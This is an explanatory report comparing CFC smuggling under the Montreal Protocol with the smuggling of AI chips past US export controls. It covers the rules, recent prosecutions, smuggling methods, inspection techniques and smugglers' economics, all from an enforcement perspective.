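# What CFC Smuggling Teaches About Enforcing Export Controls on AI Chips

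## What was CFC smuggling, and what is AI chip smuggling?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once put into refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs and related chemicals, known together as ozone-depleting substances (ODS). By the mid-1990s a black market was supplying CFCs to countries where the legal supply was running out.

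Since 2022, a second black market has emerged in AI chips, the high-performance processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States restricts their export to China, but some reach China anyway. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

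CFCs and AI chips are both ordinary commercial products. A shipment becomes illegal because of its destination, its timing, or what is declared in its shipping papers. Customs officers, diplomats and investigators worked on that problem for CFCs from the mid-1990s, and their experience may help the people now trying to control chips.

### A phase-out with two timetables

The original Protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, which are firefighting chemicals. Rich countries had to cut first. Developing countries that qualified under Article 5 of the treaty ("Article 5 countries") had a ten-year grace period. The European Union ended CFC production in 1995 and the United States in 1996, apart from exempt amounts for essential uses and for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries. Article 5 countries had to freeze their production and consumption in 1999 and could keep producing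 until 2010.

The gap between the two timetables made smuggling profitable. *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group whose staff posed as gas buyers, traces the illegal trade to that gap. While rich countries were closing their plants, China raised its CFC output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 tonnes in 1996. Demand in the rich countries continued after production stopped. Refrigerators and air conditioners leak, and those built for CFCs usually had to be altered before they could run on a substitute, so owners wanted refills. In the late 1990s a kilogram of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, cost about $2 in China and sold for $35 in the European Union as "recycled" gas.

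The word "recycled" mattered because the treaty did not restrict trade in recovered gas, and used CFC-12, once cleaned, is the same chemical as new CFC-12. *ODS Tracking*, a feasibility study for the Protocol's members (Brack, Saunders and colleagues, 2006), reports that neither the treaty's drafters nor the enforcement agencies had foreseen a black market. Governments did not amend the treaty to require import and export licenses until 1997, by which time smuggling was already established in many countries.

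A further feature of the design put great weight on paperwork. The Protocol does not measure how much gas people use, which would mean metering every repair shop. It defines a country's consumption by arithmetic:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

A government therefore needs accurate trade figures to know whether it is keeping to its own schedule. Suppose a country has stopped making CFCs. If it imports 500 tonnes and exports 500 tonnes, its consumption is zero and it has kept to the schedule. If the cylinders instead go to local garages while a shipping firm files papers showing that they were exported, the country's recorded consumption is still zero. CFCs imported under the name of another chemical are not counted at all.

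The reported figures could be badly wrong even for the world as a whole. Every tonne that one country exports should eventually be recorded as another country's import. But for 2002, governments reported exports of 44,283 tonnes of methyl chloroform, a solvent that the treaty also controls, and imports of only 23,233 tonnes. The data that Brack and colleagues reproduce put world consumption of the solvent that year at minus 5,993 tonnes.

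### Where the gas went

The first wave of smuggling ran from Russia to the United States. Russian factories still made CFCs in the mid-1990s. Brokers in Europe bought the gas, shipped it across the Atlantic, and sold it in the United States. Most of the shipping papers named a legal market in Latin America or the Caribbean as the destination. One Florida state attorney ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among the contraband coming through the port of Miami.

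Europe had its own black market, and its authorities were slower to act. By 1997, when investigators broke up the first big European ring, China had replaced Russia as the main source. Traders passed off new Chinese CFCs as recycled gas, and later more often as HCFC-22, a substitute refrigerant that was still legal.

Smuggling into both regions declined at the end of the 1990s. Brack and colleagues credit better enforcement, tighter rules on trade and use, and falling demand. But the 1999 freeze was starting to limit supply in developing countries, and illegal trade began to appear there, especially in Asia and the Pacific. Scarcity does not fully explain the smuggling into India, which was still a large CFC producer. Smugglers who brought CFCs in through Nepal also avoided India's 54 percent import tax, compared with 5 percent in Nepal. Most of this gas came from Europe, which had been a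 destination for smuggled CFCs a few years earlier and whose factories could still lawfully produce them for developing countries' basic needs.

China later agreed to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years before the treaty's deadline, with money from the Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which pays for phase-outs in developing countries.

Smuggling slowed the CFC phase-out but did not stop it. Reported world production of CFCs fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 1997 to 70,000 tonnes in 2004, even though Brack and colleagues estimated that the illegal trade was 10 to 20 percent the size of the legal trade. When governments later restricted HCFCs and then HFCs, the refrigerants that had replaced CFCs, smugglers began trading those gases too.

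### The chip and the American controls

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple multiplications at once. Training a model means repeating that arithmetic over huge quantities of data until the model's internal numbers settle at useful values. Running the finished model takes far less work per question, but the operator has to do it for every user. One chip can do only a small part of either job, so server builders mount several in one machine, and the largest AI developers connect many thousands.

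Whoever controls the supply of such chips has some control over who can build advanced AI, and the United States has tried to use that control against China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the aim is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for the most advanced models, military and civilian. The ozone treaty had a different aim, and the difference affects enforcement. The Protocol was meant to end CFC production everywhere, so each year left less gas to divert. The American rules only try to keep chips from certain buyers, and they allow production to grow without limit.

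The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of export controls on AI chips. It released its first rule on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which updated the controls a year later.

The main instrument is the license, the agency's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists four things that generally decide whether a seller needs one: what the item is, which country it is going to, who will use it, and what they will use it for. BIS reviews some license applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means the applicant should expect to be refused.

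American rules also apply to goods abroad. A re-export is a shipment out of a country that had earlier imported the goods, for example from Malaysia to China, and it can require a US license just as the first export did. So can a sale between two companies inside one foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories, such as those in Taiwan, make with American technology, even if the chips never enter the United States. Since November 2023, BIS has also required a license for sales of advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there, even if the company's data center is somewhere else. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

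Almost every state joined the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with 189 members in 2004, and each member agreed to control the same substances. The chip controls are mainly the law of one country, the United States, and the government of China, where the buyers are, opposes them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What China may buy in December 2026

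The treaty gave traders and customs services years of notice before each cut. BIS can revise its chip rules without advance notice or public comment, and it has repeatedly changed which sales are legal.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, and Nvidia had designed that chip specifically to stay within the limits for China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip.

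The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which still governed direct sales to China in early December 2026. Under the rule, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can move data to and from its memory. Nvidia's H200 and the MI325X from its rival AMD are below both limits. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation does not qualify.

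| Proposed sale | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| H200, MI325X or a weaker controlled chip, from the United States to a user in China | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| A stronger chip, such as Blackwell, to China | Presumption of denial |
| An H200 from a third country to China | Presumption of denial |
| An H200 to a Chinese company's data center outside China | Presumption of denial |

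The conditions in the first row are burdensome. The seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The Chinese buyer must screen everyone who will use the chips, including remote users.

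According to the H200 rows, a Chinese company may be able to get a license to receive the chip in Shanghai but not in its own data center in Malaysia. One likely reason for this odd difference is that a direct export from the United States has to pass through the American laboratory, and a re-export does not. An H200 in a Chinese data center may therefore be legal or contraband, depending on the route it took, which makes enforcement harder. Enforcers had the same difficulty with recycled gas in the CFC trade.

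From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, a House committee said in November, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer have arrived. Beijing, which wants its companies to rely less on American technology, has restricted imports of the H200, and around 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November awaiting Beijing's approval, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has since stopped shipping them and has not explained why.

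The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It also extended license requirements to five countries with a high risk of diversion and to data centers abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In early December, Congress was preparing to write part of the policy into law. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders had agreed to add a ban of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China to the annual defense bill, which was not yet law on 4 December.

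### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a contract manufacturer, produces the H200 in Taiwan. Server builders such as Dell and Supermicro then combine the chips with ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and cooling to make complete servers. Large customers may buy directly from the builder. Others buy from a distributor, which handles volume, or from a reseller, which deals with individual customers. Freight forwarders arrange the transport. A data center operator then installs the servers and uses them or rents out their computing power, sometimes to a customer in another country.

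The end user, the organization that finally holds and uses the goods, can thus be several sales away from Nvidia. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that Huang blamed this many-layered supply chain for the smuggling when he testified. The explanation is convenient for Nvidia, but the chain is long, and each seller relies partly on the buyer's word about where the machine will go next. Diversion, meaning delivery to someone other than the declared or authorized buyer, can happen at any sale.

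AI chip smuggling began soon after the export controls did. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people with exporting advanced chips to China through a California company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for those chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that one common route runs from Taiwan to a country such as Malaysia and then to China. They believe that even more chips leave from the United States.

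Smuggling chips along these routes differs somewhat from smuggling CFCs. A broker bringing Russian CFCs into Miami had to deceive customs in the buyers' country. Someone moving servers to China has to get past the seller and officials in the United States or a transit country. Chinese customs has no duty to enforce American law.

Some Chinese companies rent chips that stay in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand instead of importing them. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired Huang's hearing, listed such remote access alongside smuggling and third-country intermediaries as a way around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access is not smuggling, since no goods cross a border, and the CFC trade had no equivalent because a refrigerant has to be inside the machine that uses it.

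## How have smugglers got past the checks?

In 2002 a report to the Montreal Protocol's members sorted the known ways of smuggling ozone-depleting substances into five groups. Brack and colleagues kept the same five in *ODS Tracking*. Each method gets round a different check:

- Evasion: the goods cross a border without any officer properly examining them or their papers.
- Concealment: the goods go through a checkpoint hidden behind or inside something else.
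- Mislabelling: the goods travel in plain view under a false name, on the container or in the papers.
- Disguise: the smuggler changes the goods themselves so that they will pass a test.
- Diversion: the goods leave for a permitted buyer and end up with a different one.

A single shipment may use several of these methods at once. The list fits CFC smuggling better than chip smuggling. Evasion hardly appears in the big chip cases, and prosecutors have described one chip-smuggling method, using replica servers, that fits none of the five very well.

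### The chip cases and where they stand

Most of the public detail about chip smuggling comes from prosecutors in criminal cases. An indictment is an accusation, and a guilty plea settles the facts only in that defendant's case.

The largest case involves Super Micro, a server builder in California. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

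According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) both give that figure as the value of the servers diverted, but it covers everything the buyer ordered. The Justice Department's announcement gives only one figure for servers that went to China, at least $510 million, which covers a few weeks from late April to mid-May 2025. Prosecutors allege that servers went to China at other times too, so the full amount is probably higher.

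Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* dates the plea agreement to 12 November. The agreement requires Sun to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. Sun's cooperation could matter a good deal to Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

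An investigation in Houston, Operation Gatekeeper, had already produced guilty pleas a year earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced a newer case, against Greg Lui, who owns a technology company near Los Angeles.

| Case | What prosecutors describe | Status |
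|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (New York) | Servers sold to a buyer in Southeast Asia, then sent on to China | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw is charged and has pleaded not guilty. Chang is charged and at large. |
| Operation Gatekeeper (Houston) | Nvidia chips relabelled and declared as computer parts | Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan late that year. |
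| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | A real-estate company that acted as the buyer of chips bound for China | Prosecutors have brought charges. |
| Greg Lui (Los Angeles) | More than $300 million of servers sent through third countries | Charged; arrested on 1 October 2026. |
| Keelung (Taiwan) | 74 servers, out of 130, that entered China | Prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026. |

On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American prosecutions. The cases had so far led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

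### Getting across the border unseen

Evasion was common in the CFC trade because cylinders are easy to move and many borders have few guards. In July 2006, Indian officers seized 160 cylinders of CFCs and HCFCs that smugglers had brought over the land border from Bangladesh. Each held 13.6 kilograms, for a total of a little over two tonnes. There have been a great many similar seizures since 2000. In the Caribbean, officers caught speedboats full of CFC cylinders. Brack and colleagues also count it as evasion when correctly labelled gas goes through an official crossing without a license because the officer does not know that it needs one or has taken a bribe.

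The defendants in the table's chip prosecutions allegedly used warehouses, logistics companies and ordinary freight, and none of the cases depends on a secret border crossing. They had little reason to avoid US customs, because the first leg of the journey could look legal. In one Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reports, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore, and at the time exports to those countries did not need a license. An officer who stopped such a shipment would have found the goods the papers described, on their way to a country that could lawfully receive them, because the deception concerned where the goods would go after that.

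That does not prove evasion is rare, because prosecutors tend to bring cases about large shipments that left a trail of invoices and messages, and someone who carries a few chips over a border leaves much less evidence. But schemes worth hundreds of millions of dollars seem to have succeeded without evasion.

Concealment is a better match for chip smuggling, though not a close one. In July 2003, Philippine authorities inspected two shipping containers from Shanghai declared as HCFC-22, which was still legal. Two layers of HCFC-22 cylinders at the front hid 2,076 cylinders of CFC-12, 28 tonnes in all. An officer who opened the doors, read the labels and even tested a cylinder from the front row would have found only HCFC-22.

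Other smugglers hid the gas more thoroughly. A shipment from China to Japan in October 2002 contained more than 18,000 small cans of CFC-12 inside large drums, and the shipping papers listed the cargo as ethylene glycol, a common antifreeze ingredient. The most elaborate example Brack and colleagues give came from Taiwan, where investigators found cylinders with a hidden compartment, built so that a sample taken from the top valve would be legal gas.

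In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly had a logistics company repack the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China. This is a weak form of concealment, since an officer need only open a box to see what it holds. The smugglers in the Philippine case, by contrast, had prepared for an officer to look inside the container.

### False names and altered goods

False labeling is perhaps the easiest way to smuggle a gas. Most ozone-depleting substances are colorless and odorless at room temperature, so officers have little besides the label and the papers to identify them by. Similar chemical names made this harder, because officers had to distinguish between chlorofluorocarbons, hydrofluorocarbons and hydrocarbons, only some of which were controlled.

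In the Taifun case of the 1990s, traders got CFC-12 and halon from China past European customs by declaring them as another chemical. They then sold the gas as recycled. A Belgian buyer, rather than customs, uncovered the fraud by testing the gas and finding it too pure. Used refrigerant normally contains traces of oil and moisture, and this gas had none.

Operation Gatekeeper is the closest chip parallel in any of the five categories. According to the complaint against Gong, buyers obtained Nvidia chips by claiming they were for customers in the United States or in countries that required no license. The chips went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. The export papers allegedly called the goods generic computer parts. Hsu, who has pleaded guilty in the same investigation, also falsified shipping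 papers. He and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

AI chip smugglers have labeled their shipments "computer parts", which is almost true. Brack and colleagues noticed that CFC smugglers did the same, writing "refrigerant" or "pesticide" on the papers. An officer who checks a vague description against the goods will find no contradiction, and may not realize that a more exact description would have required a license.

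Still, a false label hides a chip less well than it hides a gas. Someone who knows Nvidia's products can recognize one by its shape and layout, even without the label. The smugglers seem to have depended on this. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to have them keep quiet about the chips going to China. Inspecting the chips would have had little point if relabelling had made them unrecognizable. But customs officers handle every kind of product, and few of them know what an H200 looks like. An untrained officer would see a circuit board from an unfamiliar company as an ordinary computer part.

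Smugglers have to do more than falsify the label, because the goods themselves may be tested. CFC smugglers sometimes raised the pressure in a cylinder to the level an officer would expect of a legal gas. Others dirtied new CFCs so that they would pass for used ones. The Taifun traders evidently did not do this, or did not do enough of it. A South African operation that investigators exposed in 2003 relied on a false account of where the gas came from. Smugglers brought new CFCs into the country from its neighbors and exported them to the United States as used gas, supposedly recovered from the big cooling plants in South Africa's gold mines.

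Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the real servers were gone and the defendants needed something to show in their place. This is nearly the reverse of altering a controlled chip so that it tests as a weaker, legal one, which no one is known to have done.

According to the indictment, the smugglers used thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. In August 2025 the company's compliance team visited the buyer's storage site and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. The smugglers allegedly used some of the same replicas again in December, when a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect. The day before that visit, a security camera recorded Sun and another broker moving serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while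 posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

CFC smugglers had no need for replicas. They disguised illegal gas to get it past a border, and once it was in a repair shop, nobody was likely to ask to see it. Even where the treaty allowed imports for a special purpose, such as destruction, Brack and colleagues found no system for checking where the gas finally went. A server, by contrast, remains a separate object with a number on it for years, so the manufacturer or the government can ask to see it. The replicas were meant to pass this kind of inspection, which the ozone treaty never had.

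### Goods that end up somewhere else

Smugglers diverted the Russian CFCs, which went no further than Miami even though their papers declared another destination. The European Union had a similar weakness in a procedure called inward processing, which let companies import CFCs, repackage them and export them again with tax advantages. Officials seldom checked whether the gas had left.

Diversion is also the main method in the chip cases, but the chips usually reach their declared destination before being sent on, whereas the CFCs stopped short of theirs. In the Super Micro case, many of the servers were assembled in the United States and went first to the company's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, and then, allegedly, to China. Lui allegedly also sent servers through third countries, with false papers.

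This means that chips have to be checked at their destination after they arrive. With CFCs, an officer could in principle have caught the fraud by confirming that the cylinders had left Miami, or by asking the country named on the papers whether they had arrived. The country declared for a chip shipment may truthfully confirm that the servers arrived, but they may be gone a month later.

For the same reason, the declared buyer matters more. In the Tampa case, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought chips meant for China. It was a real-estate business in name, but prosecutors say it had never completed a real-estate deal. The seller would not have needed any technical skill to ask why a realtor wanted AI chips.

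The buyer in the Super Micro case was more convincing, partly because it allegedly had help from inside the seller. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang told executives of the Southeast Asian company to place the orders. They also say that the defendants and those executives prepared false records naming the company as the end user, for the Super Micro staff who had to approve the sales. If so, senior people at Super Micro were deceiving its compliance department.

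The CFC trade carried a comparable risk. Companies could import controlled chemicals as raw material for making other products, and these quantities did not count as consumption, so an importer could have lied about the purpose. Brack and colleagues judged this an unlikely route for smuggling, because mainly large chemical companies dealt in such material. That may well have been true of chemicals, but the charges against Liaw, who sat on Super Micro's board, are a reason not to assume the same about chips. He denies the charges, and no court has decided the matter.

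### What an inspector can and cannot see

Smugglers can hide CFCs in cylinders labeled as HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm ozone. An officer may be able to spot a fake by its appearance. In 2006 DuPont warned of counterfeit cylinders in the Middle East with misspelled brand names and the wrong colors. But a careful forger avoids such mistakes, so the officer may have to check the pressure or boiling point, which takes time, and smugglers can sometimes falsify these readings. Only chemical analysis can show exactly what is in the cylinder. In St. Kitts, authorities tested gas imported as HFC-134a and found a mixture that included CFC-12.

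The same officer needs no laboratory to see what a server is supposed to be, as long as she opens the box and knows the product. She can then spot a false description such as "computer parts". But she has to switch the machine on to tell a working server from a replica, because a good replica looks right from the outside and a serial number proves little if it is on a sticker that someone can move.

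That is a nuisance in a warehouse, which may not have the power supply or cooling that these machines need. But she would not have to switch on very many. If all 2,107 of the servers that Super Micro's team counted were replicas, a single test would have been enough. Partial substitution is harder to catch, though not by much. In the Keelung case, 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China. Imagine that someone had put a replica in the place of each missing one, and that an inspector picked five of the 130 at random. The chance that all five would work is

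*(56/130) × (55/129) × (54/128) × (53/127) × (52/126) ≈ 0.013*

or about 1.3 percent. The calculation only holds if the inspector does the choosing. In the Philippine containers, the legal cylinders were at the front because that is where an officer would reach first, and a buyer with some real servers left would presumably offer those for testing. Random selection is a cheap remedy in both trades.

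An inspector can also check whether the machines are in use. The buyer in the Super Micro case ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, which lose value as newer chips come out, yet thousands of them were apparently sitting in storage. There can be an innocent explanation, such as a data center that is behind schedule. But a room full of running servers would be much harder to fake than a room full of boxes, because running servers use a lot of electricity and give off heat. A running server, unlike a gas, can also report electronic identifiers that remain when its label is removed.

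Neither the chemical test nor the power switch can establish whether goods are legal, because lawful and smuggled goods can be identical. The Belgian buyer's test was informative only because the gas's purity contradicted a specific claim the traders had made about it. Legality depends on who owns the goods, who paid for them and where they will go. In the Houston case, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, which no officer could have learned by inspecting the goods.

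### The weaknesses they share

False papers and front companies worked in both trades because the checks rely on someone to state the buyer and the destination, and that person can lie. Checking whether the story is plausible sometimes exposes the lie, but testing the goods more carefully does not. Officials could have compared the amount of "used" CFCs coming out of South Africa with the amount of gas that the mines' cooling plants could hold, and a chip seller could have asked what Janford Realtor planned to do with its order.

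The difficulty of telling what a shipment contained was largely a CFC problem, and it made identification kits, laboratories and chemical training worth paying for at every port. Customs officers who look for chips also need some training, but mostly to recognize a small number of products, and a photograph is often enough for that. For chips, it is more valuable to inspect after delivery, at the place where the buyer says the machines are, and inspectors have to turn some of them on. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers can be wrongly reassured, as Super Micro's own team apparently was.

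Customers are less likely to help catch chip smugglers than they were to help in the Taifun case. The Belgian buyer wanted recycled gas and got something else, so had a reason to object. Many garages probably bought cheap CFC-12 without asking questions, but at least some buyers in that trade were being cheated. A Chinese company that receives the smuggled Nvidia servers it ordered has got what it paid for. The manufacturer and the American government have a reason to complain, but by then the servers are in another country.

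## Does a higher value per kilogram make chips harder to stop?

A Chinese company that buys a smuggled server now pays several times the American price for a machine that weighs about as much as two adults. AI chips have a higher value density (price divided by weight) than CFCs, so a smuggler can get the same value past officials in fewer boxes. This makes chips harder to stop, but a high price also helps the people doing the checking, which offsets part of the smuggler's advantage.

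### A container of gas and a single server

In February 2000, Malaysian customs seized four containers with 4,600 cylinders of CFCs inside, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency. That is 1,150 cylinders per container. The standard disposable cylinder held 13.6 kilograms, so a container of this kind carried about

*1,150 × 13.6 kg = 15,640 kg*

or 15.6 tonnes. At $4 a kilogram, the market price that Brack and colleagues assumed in 2006, the gas was worth about $63,000. They put the illegal trade at 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, which would fill roughly 450 to 900 containers.

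A smuggler's earnings depend on the gap between the buying price and the selling price. In the late 1990s, CFC-12 sold for $2 in China and $35 in Europe, so a smuggler made a gross margin of about $516,000 on each container.

A server with eight B300s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is a good example for chips. Nvidia's own version, the DGX B300, weighs 168 kilograms according to Nvidia's specifications. In November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip server that cost $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) summarizes the Washington Post investigation that reported both price ranges. The table uses $550,000 for the US price and $3 million for the Chinese price.

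| | CFC-12, China to Europe, late 1990s | B300 server, United States to China, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying price per kg | $2 | $3,300 |
| Selling price per kg | $35 | $17,900 |
| Gross margin per kg | $33 | $14,600 |
| Load | One container, 15,640 kg | One server, 168 kg |
| Gross margin per load | $516,000 | $2,450,000 |

On these figures, a smuggler earns as much from one server as from almost five containers of gas. At $4 a kilogram, a year of illegal CFC trade was worth less than the Shenzhen price of 20 of these servers. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the difference, but it would still be large.

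The Chinese price is the weakest number here because it is an asking price. *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that B300 servers were out of stock in Shenzhen at $3 million, but few buyers may be paying that much. In June, the DGX B300 was selling for about $1.1 million on the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. At that price, the margin on a server is about $550,000, slightly more than on one container of CFC-12.

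Large quantities of chips still take up a lot of room. Servers for 100,000 chips would number 12,500 and weigh 2,100 tonnes, less than a third of the lowest estimate for a year's illegal CFCs. But a packaged server fills almost a cubic meter. Perhaps 25 to 30 would fit in a 20-foot container, stacked two high, so all 12,500 would need 400 to 500 containers, which is close to the low estimate for the CFC trade. Smugglers can save space by moving the chips without the servers, but then the buyer has to find other servers for them.

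### The smuggler's calculation

Whether a shipment is worth attempting depends on four quantities:

*expected profit = G − H − (p × L)*

*G* is the price gap, *H* is the cost of handling (freight, false papers, bribes), *p* is the probability of being caught, and *L* is the loss if caught. *L* includes any fine and the price the smuggler would have received for the lost goods.

If handling costs nothing, the smuggler breaks even when *p* equals *G* divided by *L*. For a B300 server at its November price, *G* is $2.45 million. If the authorities seize the server and do nothing else, *L* is $3 million, and the smuggler profits on average if the chance of being caught is below 82 percent. A fine of twice the purchase price raises *L* to $4.1 million and lowers the break-even point to 60 percent.

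Repeating this calculation for earlier dates requires earlier prices. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, reported a price of about 7 million yuan in April. According to Benzinga, the server cost around 4 million yuan ($570,000) in China in late 2025, compared with roughly $500,000 in the United States.

| Goods | Selling price ÷ buying price | Break-even chance of being caught, seizure only | Break-even chance with a fine of twice the purchase price |
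|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 in Europe, late 1990s | 17.5 | 94% | 85% |
| B300 server, late 2025 | 1.1 | 12% | 5% |
| B300 server, April 2026 | 1.8 | 45% | 21% |
| B300 server, November 2026 | 5.5 | 82% | 60% |

CFC-12, though cheap and heavy, gave smugglers more room for failure than the chip does even now. That room depends on the ratio of the resale price to the purchase price, not on weight. Someone with $550,000 in the 1990s could have bought 275 tonnes of CFC-12 and made about $9 million, far more than the same money earns on a B300. But they would have had to get almost 18 containers into Europe and find buyers for all of the gas. A higher value per kilogram helps smugglers by reducing handling costs and the number of border crossings.

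The formula treats the smuggler as one person. In practice, brokers, front companies and freight firms share the margin, and some run far greater risks than others.

### What the margin can buy

Handling costs for chips are tiny compared with their value. A Chinese student received $600 for carrying six Nvidia chips through customs in Singapore, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Semafor retold in 2024. Each chip was worth tens of thousands of dollars, so the fee was well under 1 percent of the six chips' total value.

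The difference between the trades is clearest in air freight. At an assumed rate of $10 a kilogram, flying a 208-kilogram packaged server would cost about $2,100, or 0.4 percent of its American price. The same rate would have taken almost a third of the CFC smuggler's margin in Europe, and in 2006 it would have been more than twice what the gas was worth. CFCs therefore went mostly by sea and land, through ports and border posts where officers could learn to look for them. Chip smugglers can also use air freight, which gives them many more routes to choose from.

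A bribe of a given size is also easier to cover when the shipment is worth more. Traders in HFCs, the refrigerants that came later, told the Environmental Investigation Agency's investigators that they routinely bribed border officials. A $50,000 bribe would have taken most of the value of a CFC container in 2006, but it would take only 2 percent of the margin on a single B300 server at November's prices.

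Large margins can also pay for a buyer that looks legitimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes two likely methods. Smugglers can use shell companies to buy small lots from resellers, or they can set up a real cloud-computing business abroad, order in bulk from server builders, and send part of each order on to China. The second method costs much more, and few CFC traders would have found it worthwhile.

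Fines are often small compared with such profits. In the Taifun case, a German court fined the company's director the equivalent of €230,000, roughly 1 percent of what its 650 tonnes of CFCs could have earned at the prices above. American export law can be much harsher. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that in February 2026, BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, for illegal shipments worth $126 million. But Applied Materials is a large company with assets to seize, while a shell company can have none left by the time it is fined.

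Smugglers have also been able to outspend enforcers. CNAS estimated that three reported smuggling cases had probably brought in $140 million in profit, while BIS's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

### What the price can buy for the enforcers

A government can spend more on safeguards for each unit when the product is expensive. In 2006, a cylinder of CFC-12 was worth about $54. One percent of that would have been 54 cents, enough to track the cylinder with a label but not to pay for a chemical test. A B300 chip, counted as one-eighth of a $550,000 server, costs almost $69,000. One percent of that is nearly $700, which could pay for inspections after delivery or for technology that shows roughly where the chip is. A 1 percent charge on 100,000 chips would raise about $69 million, more than the whole enforcement budget in the CNAS comparison.

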